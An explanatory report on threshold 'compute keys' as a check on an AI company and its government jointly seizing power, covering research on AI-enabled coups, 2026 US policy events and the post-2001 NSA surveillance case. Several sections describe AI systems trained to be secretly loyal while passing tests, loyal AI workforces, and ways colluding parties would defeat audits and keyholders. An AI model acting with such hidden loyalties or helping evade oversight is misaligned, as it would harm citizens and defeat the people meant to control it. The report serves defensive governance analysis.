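# Who could hold the keys to AI compute if an AI company and its government seized power together

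## What a joint power grab is and what compute keys are meant to do

A joint power grab is an illegitimate seizure of power in which the leaders of an AI company cooperate with the executive of its host state. The host state is the country where the company and its main data centres are located and whose law governs them. The executive is the head of state or government, together with the officials, agencies and forces they direct. Several researchers have proposed a safeguard relevant to such a grab, in which large computing clusters run only when a number of independent parties approve.

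Suppose a company has trained an AI system well ahead of its rivals' and has not released it. A president who expects to lose the next election asks for sole use of it, without the refusals that the company trains into its public products, and the chief executive agrees. The president's staff use the system to find gaps in election law, track opponents and rewrite the software of the army's drones. In return, the justice ministry drops its case against the company. The government seizes rival firms' data centres under an emergency law, gives the chips to the company, and lets the chief executive influence who runs the ministries. Neither side could have done this alone, because the president could not have built the system and the company could not have taken its competitors' chips or commanded the drones.

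### What AI changes about seizing power

Seizing a state has always required people to carry it out. Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, attributes this to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. It argues that AI more capable than top human experts would weaken this protection through three risk factors.

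The first is a workforce of AI systems loyal only to an institution's leaders. A system is loyal in this sense if its training leads it to follow the leaders' instructions even when they conflict with the law or with someone else's instructions. Forethought gives the example of an army that buys combat robots in a hurry while tensions with a rival power rise. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order.

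Secret loyalty is the second factor. If most of a company's engineers were already AI systems, its chief executive could order them to train the next generation to be secretly loyal to him or her while still passing every test. That generation would train its successor the same way, until a secretly loyal system was deployed in the army or the civil service. In April 2025 the authors thought this would be very difficult to do unnoticed because it took a lot of skilled human work. They expected the automation of AI research to remove that obstacle.

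The third factor is exclusive access to dangerous capabilities. A handful of people might have sole use of the best systems for designing weapons, breaking into computers, planning strategy or persuading voters. Rising costs could leave fewer companies at the frontier, and a company's leaders could keep the strongest version to themselves, citing security. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could probably run millions or even billions of copies of such a system. Whoever controlled them could put more labour into military research and hacking than the whole world does now. Unlike the first two factors, exclusive access matters even if armies and governments have not yet started using AI systems.

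Loyal machines matter so much because a coup depends largely on persuading soldiers to go along with it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups by what soldiers expect of one another. No one wants to end up on the losing side, so plotters capture a radio station and announce that the army is already with them. If nobody contradicts the broadcast, soldiers start to believe it and fall in line. A small part of an army can win this way, but it can also fail, because any officer who hears the broadcast may refuse. A robot trained to obey one person would not refuse, and Davidson thinks a loyal tenth of an automated force would be enough if the other nine tenths did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

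Refusal can also come later, and from civilians. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. Officials can drag their feet, resign or talk to a journalist, and workers can strike. Once AI systems can do these people's jobs, a ruler can dismiss them and lose little. Large projects also stop needing many willing people. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak; a small group with an AI workforce could attempt something on that scale without convincing anyone that it was acceptable.

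Developers could train military AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, and Forethought expects some pressure on them to do so. Such a system might refuse more dependably than a frightened conscript. But in a joint power grab, the executive and the company would be the ones specifying how these systems behave and training them.

### Two actors instead of one

In most of Forethought's scenarios, one person seizes power: the director of a national AI project who surrounds the White House with secretly loyal robots, a president who hacks the army's machines, or a chief executive with a private swarm of drones. Davidson likewise treats executive coups and corporate coups as separate types. Davidson told AXRP that a head of state has little need of secret loyalties, because they can openly claim that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. Company leaders are outside the chain of command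 and can't make that claim, so secret loyalties matter more to them.

Few authors have written about a company and the executive seizing power together, and the effects described here are inferred from Forethought's premises. The company can build what the executive wants, and the executive can make its use official, so they have less to hide. Anything they still want to hide is harder to find, because the department that would test military systems for secret loyalties answers to the executive, and the company that would have to open its training records to the testers does not want an honest result.

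Some of Forethought's recommended safeguards also rely on the company and the government checking each other. Contracts would let either side veto an especially dangerous project, which Forethought considers a particularly promising approach. Terms of service would forbid certain government uses, and the government could not change them alone. Regulators would have to approve some developments in advance. These safeguards can stop either party from acting alone, but they fail if both agree. Forethought also lists legislatures, courts, auditors, the company's own staff and competing companies as safeguards, and a pact between the company and the executive would not by itself remove them.

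Competing companies can check a power grab, but a government has a legal means of weakening them that no chief executive has. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* assumes that one company has a commanding lead, and concedes that a takeover is harder if others stay close. By early 2026 several companies were competing for the lead, according to the same group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*. However, the Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In AI 2027, the group's best-known scenario, the White House draws up a plan to use the Act to take trailing companies' data centres and give them to the leading company, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. In the CEO takeover scenario, the president does use the Act this way.

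The AI Futures Project offers one of the few published estimates of how likely a power grab is. Its team's guesses at the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, provided that AI itself does not take over, range from 2% to 20%. The probability is higher if takeovers by small groups are included, simply because that counts more ways it could happen. A footnote leaves open whether a group is more likely to succeed than one person. A group can have access to more of the company's systems and leaves fewer people to blow the whistle, but powerful AI may make human allies unnecessary, and many of today's prominent authoritarian regimes look more like one-person takeovers. None of the guesses is specifically for a company and a government's executive branch acting together.

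A partnership of this kind is also weaker than a lone plotter in one way, because the partners have reason to fear each other. A president cannot easily check what a company has trained into its system, and a chief executive cannot easily stop a president from nationalising the firm. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chief executive plants the secret loyalties out of fear that the government will take control, and years later the president is a figurehead while the chief executive makes the decisions. Mutual suspicion might stop a joint grab before it starts, but it might equally mean that a successful one ends with a single ruler.

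In published scenarios, a company and the state gain joint control through administrative decisions rather than a coup. In one of the two endings of AI 2027, the US government merges the leading AI projects under an oversight committee of company leaders and officials. The project then builds a superintelligence, a system much better than any human at every cognitive task, and aligns it to the committee, whose members get extremely good advice on how to further their own goals. They happen to use their power in ways that are largely good for the world, and they release the AI to the public. The AI Futures Project has since called this concentration of power a "less-than-desirable" part of the story. 80,000 Hours imagines an Oversight Council of officials and executives, which the government sets up because it fears China. The leading company holds only three of the nine seats, but its AI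 systems come to draft most of the proposals and its models evaluate the options.

A government creates each body with at least a claim to legal authority, so neither begins as a joint power grab. Either would become one when its members used the AI to put themselves beyond the reach of elections, courts or dismissal. An outsider might have trouble telling when that happened.

### How compute keys would work

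All of these scenarios depend on compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. A loyal AI workforce needs a lot of it, and so does the training run that plants a secret loyalty. Compute is also easier to control than software. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that large-scale AI work is detectable, that users can be shut out of physical chips, and that a few firms dominate the supply chain.

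A compute key is a cryptographic approval without which a cluster will not start, or will not keep running, a given job. The people or institutions whose approvals count are the keyholders, and the threshold is the number of approvals required, out of all the keys issued. If the scheme worked, some of the human refusal that automation takes out of armies and ministries would come back at the data centre. In outline it would go like this:

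1. A developer submits a job, such as training a new model or running an existing one on many thousands of chips, and describes what the job is for.
2. The keyholders review the description and decide whether the job is acceptable.
3. Each holder who approves signs the job with a private key, a secret number that only this holder has. The signature covers that job and no other.
4. The chips check the signatures and begin only when there are enough valid ones to reach the threshold. With five keys and a threshold of four, three signatures leave the chips idle.

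In some versions, the chips also need an operating licence that expires unless the key holders renew it, so the holders can stop work already under way by refusing.

Reviewing jobs would be hard because keyholders need to know enough about a job to judge it, but the details may be trade secrets or private data. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove a claim about a training run without revealing the underlying details. Even a full description of a job may not help much against a power grab. In discussing how AI models might spot misuse, Forethought observes that some misuse shades into legal activity such as lobbying, and that searching for software flaws to exploit them looks a lot like searching for them to fix them. Keyholders would have the same difficulty judging a job described as "legal research for the president's office",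 which could be almost anything.

What the keys can prevent also depends on which jobs need a signature. Keys that covered only training would not stop the president in the opening example, who is using a system that has already been trained. Sastry and colleagues considered the riskiest uses of trained models as well as training runs.

The idea goes back at least to Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which calls it "shareable execution control". The simplest case is a program that will not run until several users have entered their passwords. Critch and Krueger suggested that an institute worried about the risks a rival developer might take could offer the rival some control over its own technology in exchange for some control over the rival's. They also warned that the people sharing control might shut the system down so often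 that sharing it was no longer worthwhile, and that anyone malicious who got hold of the shutdown mechanism could threaten a society that had come to depend on the system.

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues proposed building the idea into the chips, under the name of multiparty control. The hardware would process a workload only when all the parties had signed it, and digital "votes" and "vetoes" would decide how large amounts of compute are used. They cited as a precedent nuclear weapons that unlock only when more than one authorised person takes part. They called the proposal speculative and thought that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. They were also unsure how it would shift power, because it could restrain a lone actor but could also give enormous power to everyone with a veto. Later that year the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposed additions to AI chips that would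 allow control by several countries.

Nobody had built such a system by April 2026. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point feasibility scale and gave multiparty control the lowest rating, as a concept with no prototype. Ansari found that basic questions were still open, including how to manage the keys, what the chips should do if a key holder doesn't respond, and who chooses the holders.

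A joint power grab makes it harder to choose who should hold the keys. Critch and Krueger wanted protection against a reckless developer, and Sastry and colleagues wanted it against lone actors whose decisions affect everyone else. For a domestic scheme, Sastry and colleagues list government regulators, independent auditors and an international body as possible holders. A regulator's key is an obstacle to a company acting alone, and a company's key would be an obstacle to a president acting alone. But if the company and the executive both sign, only another holder could refuse.

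## How the company's and the government's keys can fall together

Suppose a scheme issues n keys and sets the threshold at k, so that a job runs once k keys have signed it. A keyholder has fallen when the people behind a power grab can get its signature, whether because the holder joined them, gave in to a threat, or was replaced by someone more willing. If the holders who have not fallen have m keys, the people behind the grab can collect n − m signatures, and they fail if n − m is less than k. The remaining holders therefore need at least n − k + 1 keys between them to block the grab, and any set of holders with that many keys is a blocking group. With five keys and a threshold of four, any two refusals are enough.

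This rule follows from the definition of a threshold. The results below are this report's deductions from the published designs, not findings by the designs' proposers.

### If every domestic holder might fall

An outside holder is a keyholder, such as an allied government, that neither the company nor any institution of the host state appoints or commands. All other keyholders are domestic holders, and d is the number of keys they hold.

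Suppose the designers think that every domestic holder might fall, including the legislature and the courts. A grab could then collect all d domestic signatures, so k, the number required, must be larger than d. A lawful job that every domestic holder freely approves, such as training a model for the health service, also has only d signatures. It needs k − d more from outside holders, and if they refuse, it does not run. The chips check only whether a signature is valid, and a judge's signature is valid whether or not soldiers are in the room. So any scheme that still blocks the grab after all the domestic holders have fallen also lets outsiders block lawful use.

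More elaborate rules, such as giving some holders more weight or requiring one signature from a court and one from an ally, do not avoid this problem. Any rule that depends only on who has signed must either allow or block a job signed by all the domestic holders and no one else. If it allows the job, a power grab that has captured all those holders succeeds. If it blocks the job, outsiders can stop a job that all the country's own institutions want.

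Designers can reduce the problem. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from compute controls, which would reduce the amount of lawful work that outsiders could stop but change nothing for jobs large enough to need keys. Designers could also add a duress key, which looks genuine to anyone watching but stops the chips from running the job, like the alarm code a bank clerk can enter during a robbery. It would help a judge who wants to refuse but signs under threat, though not if the judge agreed with the president or had been replaced by someone the president chose.

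The result concerns what outsiders could do, and in practice they might refuse only a power grab. It also assumes that all the domestic holders might give in together. Designers who are confident that at least one essential domestic holder would stand firm can set the threshold at d, so that all the domestic holders together can run any job without outside help. Much of the disagreement about who should hold keys is about whether that confidence is justified.

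### An example with nine keys

Suppose a scheme has nine keys. The company holds two, the executive two, the legislature one and the high court one, so six are domestic. Three allied governments hold one each.

At a threshold of 6, the company and the executive have four signatures and are two short. The other holders have five keys, one more than they need to block the job. But if the company and the executive also gain the legislature and the court, they have six signatures, and the allies can do nothing. Higher thresholds make the allies matter:

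| Threshold | Keys that must refuse to block a job | Allied signatures a grab needs once all six domestic keys have fallen |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | none |
| 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |

Allied signatures can also replace domestic ones. At a threshold of 6, the company and the executive could approve a job without the legislature or the court if two allies signed, and at 7 they would need all three allies. The legislature and the court can block a job without an ally's help only if the threshold is 8 or higher. Adding foreign keys as an extra safeguard may therefore weaken the domestic safeguards unless the threshold rises too.

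If the company and the executive tried to seize power together, their four keys would protect no better than one. Splitting them among more ministries or more of the company's managers would add keys without adding anyone likely to refuse.

### Why separate holders may not be independent

Counting keys shows whose keys a power grab needs, but not how likely it is to get them. Suppose the threshold is again 6 and all three allies refuse, so the company and the executive need both the legislature and the court. If, for illustration, each institution has a 20% chance of falling, independently of the other, the chance that both fall is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

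Now suppose that 15% of the time, a single emergency order makes both keys fall at once. In the other 85% of cases, the keys still fall independently, with a 4% chance that both do. The total chance that both fall is therefore 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.04 = 0.184, or about 18%.

The order raises each institution's chance of falling from 20% to 32%, but this accounts for only a minority of that increase. If each institution's total risk stays at 20%, with 15 percentage points of it due to the order, a grab still gets both about 15% of the time. That is almost four times as often as in the first calculation, even though each institution is just as reliable.

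Adding more domestic holders helps much less if the same emergency order can reach them all. A third institution with an independent 20% risk would cut the original 4% to 0.8%. If the order reaches that institution as well, the 18% falls only to about 16%, and adding more institutions within its reach can never bring the risk below 15%. An outside holder that the order cannot reach would therefore do more good than several domestic ones, though allies may have weaknesses in common too.

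### How one holder's fall brings down another's

Legal compulsion, such as an emergency order, is the most direct of several ways one key holder's fall can lead to another's. The executive branch can order a company to hand over its machines or sign a job, and a company that refuses breaks the law. A chief executive who wants to cooperate may welcome the order, because he or she can then tell the board and staff that the company had no choice. The executive branch might also use these powers to take the legislature's and the court's keys, since each key is stored on a device in a building that the police can enter.

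The company and the government can also influence each other more slowly, through contracts and favours. The government can give the company business or drop an investigation into it, and the company's leaders can fund election campaigns. Once the two are cooperating, a legislator who refuses to go along may both lose donations and face a challenger from the president's party.

A key normally belongs to an office, so whoever takes over the office can sign. A president who can dismiss the head of an agency can get its signature by replacing a head who refuses. Judges usually have more secure terms, but in some countries a legislature friendly to the president can add seats to a court or confirm loyalists when judges retire. In those countries, losing the legislature's key could mean losing the court's as well.

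The company and the executive can use secrecy to deceive key holders who remain loyal to the constitution. The company writes the job description and the executive decides what to classify, so together they can present a job as routine defence work. The legislature and the court may then both sign because they have read the same false account, and neither would know that anything was wrong.

Appeals to national security help with all of this because they justify emergency orders and secrecy, and make refusal look like helping an enemy. Judges and legislators mostly depend on the executive for evidence about foreign threats, so one alarming briefing can sway several of them. It may also sway allied governments that fear the same rival.

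### Companies and the US government in 2026

No country had compute keys in 2026, but dealings between American AI companies and the Trump administration that year give some idea of how strong these channels are. None of these dealings is evidence of a planned power grab. The two sides grew closer at times and were in open conflict at others, occasionally within the same week.

The clearest conflict was between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), drawing on the court's opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February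 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. In March the department declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

A company had publicly refused the executive despite considerable harm to itself, which is what a designer would want from a keyholder. But the department had other suppliers. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) mentions new deals between the government and other frontier AI companies during the standoff. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. A president planning to seize power would not need every AI company to cooperate; one with a model and data centres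 close to the frontier might be enough.

In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to reject the company's challenge to a parallel designation under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Lin's ruling remained in effect, and that the dissenting appeals judge did not think the law covered a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, arguing that the decision put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.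 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full appeals court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The September decision does not show that the judges gave way to pressure, since they may have found the national-security argument sound. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security functions. An executive branch that wanted to remove a company's compute key could make a similar argument, because the key would give the company an even more direct way to stop such functions. However, the case did not concern keys and settles nothing about them.

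The executive was not united either. The government wanted access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Axios's *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that, in April, an administration official said there was progress with the White House but not with the Defense Department. Two executive departments that each hold a key might therefore not always sign together. Still, a president who can dismiss both department heads can settle their disagreement.

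#### Government approval of who may use a model

Mythos also led the White House to take a larger role in deciding who could use frontier models. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos to about 70 more companies, as The Next Web reported in *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing before release and explicitly stated that it did not create mandatory licensing. Some officials had wanted mandatory testing. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, who still influenced AI policy after leaving the White House, secured the voluntary version and a shorter testing period of 30 days.

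Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, a related model that Anthropic had just released for general use. Anthropic withdrew both from public access. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to add guardrails against misuse of Fable's hacking abilities (PYMNTS, *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*). On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, without being ordered to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the company received permission for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress argues that the controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. That is plausible, and it would mean that the government can get other companies to comply by coercing one, but OpenAI may also have shared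 the government's security concerns.

The arrangement became more formal in July. CNBC reported that a new programme called Gold Eagle let the government decide which companies and organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the two companies had previously made themselves. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report and notes that the White House called participation voluntary, while CNBC's sources disagreed. If the report is right, Gold Eagle resembled a compute key scheme with the executive as the only keyholder, except that it controlled access to models rather than to chips.

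The companies complied, though not all willingly, and lost control over their products. A joint seizure of power would need a friendlier partnership. The Center for American Progress describes how a president could abuse the power to choose partners. The administration could secretly grant early access to the Republican National Committee before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee, or approve a model from a company in which the president had invested while holding back a competitor's. Both cases are hypothetical and rely more on favours and secrecy than on force.

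When the White House finalised the secret testing rules in August, it planned to share the details only with selected companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Several senators wrote to ask for information, and members of both parties backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would move oversight into a civilian framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". The legislature was acting separately from the executive, but legislators who have to ask what the rules are would have trouble judging whether a job submitted under them was what it seemed.

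#### The September accord and the pause in code-breaking research

Four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia also signed, as did Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised to set up internal controls, hire independent auditors and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that it gives no public authority the right to receive the auditors' reports or to punish anyone.

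The accord is the best example of closeness among the year's events. It also shows how an apparently independent check can depend on the people it is meant to restrain. An auditor who is hired by the company and reports to its board would be a poor keyholder if the company and the government tried to seize power together.

Political donations were another tie between the two sides. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes an "alliance" between Trump and technology leaders, and reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. The donations appear in public election records, and nothing suggests that they bought a particular decision, but they show that a company's leaders can become major supporters of a president whose government regulates them. House Speaker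 Mike Johnson joined the executives at the White House. There was some friction even at the signing, where Amodei said the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

A more secretive case became public in December. OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, that it is unclear whether all of them did, and that the discussions stayed secret for months. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds, citing The New York Times, that any further research was to stay within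 a small team working closely with the agency. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

If the request happened as reported, it was an attempt to restrain a dangerous capability, and VandeHei considers it smart and proactive. Officials also had a good reason for secrecy, because they feared that China might steal the work. In a joint grab, the same kind of arrangement would help the company and the government use a dangerous capability rather than restrain it. A few officials and company employees would know about the capability and give similar reasons for keeping it secret, and any other keyholder would have to rely on their account of what it was for.

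## The view that domestic checks can be made strong enough

People who think a country can protect itself against a joint seizure of power point out that a government is made up of many bodies, and that most of them would be worse off after one. An agreement between a president and a chief executive would not include those bodies, or the rival AI companies that could lose their chips. An opposition party can return to power only if there are elections to win, and judges lose their authority once officials stop obeying their orders. In a federal country, state or provincial governments have their own police, courts and voters, and in the United States they also run the elections.

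A compute key scheme can do without foreign holders if at least one domestic holder whose signature is essential would refuse to support a seizure of power. The nine-key example gave the legislature a single key, which the president's own party might control. A scheme could instead give one key each to the company, the executive, the president's party in the legislature, the largest opposition party, the high court, a council of state governments and a rival AI company, and require six of the seven to sign. The company, the executive and the president's party would then need signatures from three of the other four holders, so any two of those four could stop them by refusing. This allocation is an illustration, not a published proposal. Its drawback is that the opposition and the rival company could together hold up the leading company's ordinary work, one for political advantage and the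 other for commercial advantage.

### What Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend

In their Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out a detailed plan for checks of this kind. They also recommend sharing information with allied countries where possible and, ideally, having allies help oversee any centralised national AI project, but one country could adopt most of their recommendations alone. They do not propose compute keys, although they suggest that AI research using a lot of compute could need sign-off from more people.

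Much of the plan is about keeping more people informed. AI companies would report what their models can do, including models that only their own staff use, and who is using the models, for what, and with how much compute. The reports would go to many of the company's employees, executive officials, expert bodies and several legislators from every major party. Independent auditors would have enough access to verify the reports, and AI systems would alert outside parties if someone asked for help with a coup. If a company and its government tried to seize power together, reporting to opposition legislators would matter most, because a president may be able to count on his or her own party to stay silent.

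Forethought recommends that the armed forces use several suppliers. Robot manufacturers would also need to design their robots with AI from different companies, because a single company's system used by all of them could plant the same secret loyalty in every robot. Davidson described a more concrete version to AXRP, in which one company's system controls a robot and another company's system can shut it down. Two companies that train their systems separately could also audit each other's systems for secret loyalties.

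The plan would also have companies train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. More speculatively, Forethought suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. It also suggests that orders to large groups of these weapons should need several people's approval, and that perhaps a court should be able to veto unlawful orders.

It is hard to say what a law-abiding AI should do when the law is unclear. Following the intentions of whoever wrote its instructions gives that person too much power, a committee it defers to could stage the coup, and someone may find a loophole if it follows only the text of the law. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that the AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that obedience can go too far, since the United States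 began with an illegal separation from Britain. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of the approach might lock in too much.

Forethought advises against merging a country's frontier AI work into one project unless other risks make that necessary. Nobody outside such a project would understand its systems well enough to audit them. The project would have no competitors pushing it to share its best models, and the whole government would depend on it. A merger could still make theft harder and ease the pressure to race. Davidson told AXRP that existing safeguards were so poor that a very well designed central project might improve on them, though several regulated projects would be safer still. Davidson also gave a "very made up" estimate of about 10% for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States.

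### Deterring opportunists

Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if it were easy. A president with sole, unmonitored use of a powerful system might be tempted, but might never start if that first meant dismissing the auditors, changing a law and explaining why. Forethought therefore thinks that modest barriers might prevent most coup attempts.

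No data support "most", and it is hard to see how anyone could collect them, because people who were never tempted leave no record. Forethought does not mention that the argument is stronger with two plotters, because one of them has to raise the subject, and a chief executive who proposes a coup to a president gives the president material for blackmail. Each barrier that the two have to discuss makes the proposal more explicit. But partners can also drift into seizing power. A president might ask only for early use of a model, the company might agree only in the hope of a favour, and neither would need to mention a coup until much later.

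### Which safeguards survive an agreement

Forethought expects some safeguards to last because no single party can remove them. If the company and the executive seized power together, those safeguards would depend on whether removing them also required someone else's consent. Forethought does not analyze that case, so the table below is an inference from its descriptions of each measure.

| Safeguard | If the company and the executive agree |
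|---|---|
| Vetoes over each other's projects | Lapses at once, because both waive it |
| Limits on government use in the company's terms of service | Lapses, because the two can amend their contract |
| AI trained to obey the law | Lasts until the company retrains or replaces the systems |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Lapses if the partners choose the auditor; can last if the legislature does |
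| Reports to legislators of all parties | Lasts if a statute requires it, though the partners can falsify or classify the contents |
| Several AI suppliers | Lasts until the executive stops buying from the others or takes their chips |
| No single central project | Lasts until the executive merges the projects, which may take money or powers from the legislature |
| Employees who can object or leak | Lasts as long as the company needs them |

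The mutual veto is the worst loss, because Forethought expects it to address a significant part of the risk. A contract, or preferably a statute, could repair it by barring either side from waiving its veto without the consent of a legislative committee that includes the opposition. This would add a third holder, as a compute key scheme does. Forethought observes that laws are harder to establish and remove than company policies, and most of the entries in the table depend on that difference.

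Law-abiding AI is a weaker check than it looks, even before anyone retrains it. Once a president has lawfully declared an emergency, many orders that would otherwise be illegal become legal, and a friendly legislature can legalise more. In one of Forethought's own scenarios, judges under pressure allow a president to replace officials with AI systems that make only minimal checks for legality.

#### Whether rival companies would help

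A rival AI company has the expertise to notice what a legislator would miss, and a commercial reason to object. It can also provide other institutions with AI similar in strength to its competitor's. Auditors and police forces will need good AI to keep up with whoever misuses it. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, compares this to the police needing cars to catch criminals in cars.

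Cotra doubts that rivals will stay close enough. The leading companies have been within a few months of one another, but if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could make one company's systems vastly more powerful than everyone else's. Society might then have to rely on that company's AI for protection against the same AI. Regulators could try to keep several companies level, but Cotra notes that this is hard to do and that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. Cotra prefers to require companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would have to verify that companies followed both rules.

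The first of these rules would help a lot to prevent a joint seizure of power, because it would end exclusive access without anyone having to prove bad intent. But it would also put dangerous capabilities on open sale, and Forethought wants to avoid that for weapons design and hacking. Rivals may also not want to resist. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, other companies signed contracts with the government. A rival that holds a key might agree to sign in exchange for a share of the business.

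### Warrantless surveillance in the United States, 2001–2008

No company and government have yet used AI to seize power together, but companies and executive branches have colluded before. On 4 October 2001, just over three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some international phone calls and emails without the court orders that a 1978 law normally required. The agency also collected records of who had contacted whom, according to the classified version of a review by five agencies' internal watchdogs (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009).

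Nobody seems to have set out to break the law. According to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009), the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, asked the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, whether the agency could do more against terrorism. Hayden said it could do nothing more under its existing authority. When asked what it could do with more authority, he put together a list of what would be useful and technically possible.

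#### The companies

The programme needed telephone companies, and in May 2006 USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had given the NSA their customers' calling records. JURIST's *Qwest cites privacy law basis for refusing NSA access to phone data* (2006) reports that Qwest was the only company approached that had refused. Its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, had learned that the NSA had no warrant and concluded that the requests violated telecommunications law. USA Today qualified its report in June, saying its sources could not document that BellSouth or Verizon had handed over bulk records, according to JURIST's *Newspaper hedges report on telecom cooperation with NSA on phone records* (2006).

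Nacchio's lawyer said in The Vindicator's *CIA director nominee defends surveillance* that the NSA kept asking until Nacchio left Qwest in June 2002. Nacchio also alleged that the government had denied Qwest contracts after an earlier refusal, in February 2001, which ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* reports from court documents. That claim needs some caution because Nacchio made it while fighting an insider-trading conviction, and it dates the refusal to months before Bush's programme began.

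Qwest's refusal did not stop the programme. Legislators whom NSA officials had briefed told USA Today that the database was "enormous but incomplete". The refusal may have left a gap, but the NSA did not need every company, and it could avoid those that asked awkward questions. According to the digital-rights group EFF's summary of a leaked report by the NSA's inspector general, one company wanted to consult outside lawyers in 2003. The agency dropped the company because it did not want the lawyers to know about the programme. A compute key would have made a difference here only if the job could not run without the refusing company's signature.

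#### Congress, the court and the Justice Department

Legislators of both parties knew about the programme almost from the start. Hayden and White House officials first briefed the leaders of the two intelligence committees on 25 October 2001, and the NSA gave 17 briefings to members of Congress or their staff before the press exposed the programme. Hayden told the inspectors general that nobody at these briefings had suggested stopping it. On the special court that normally approves such surveillance, only the presiding judge knew of the programme from January 2002 to January 2006.

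The disclosure that Forethought recommends seems to have failed here because the legislators could do little with what they heard. Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in 2003 that he could not endorse the activities and that secrecy prevented him from consulting staff or lawyers. He kept a copy of the letter in a safe, and the programme continued. If Rockefeller had held a compute key, the same doubts would have meant one fewer signature. Requiring keyholders to agree before a programme can run would reverse the default under briefings, where it continues unless someone objects.

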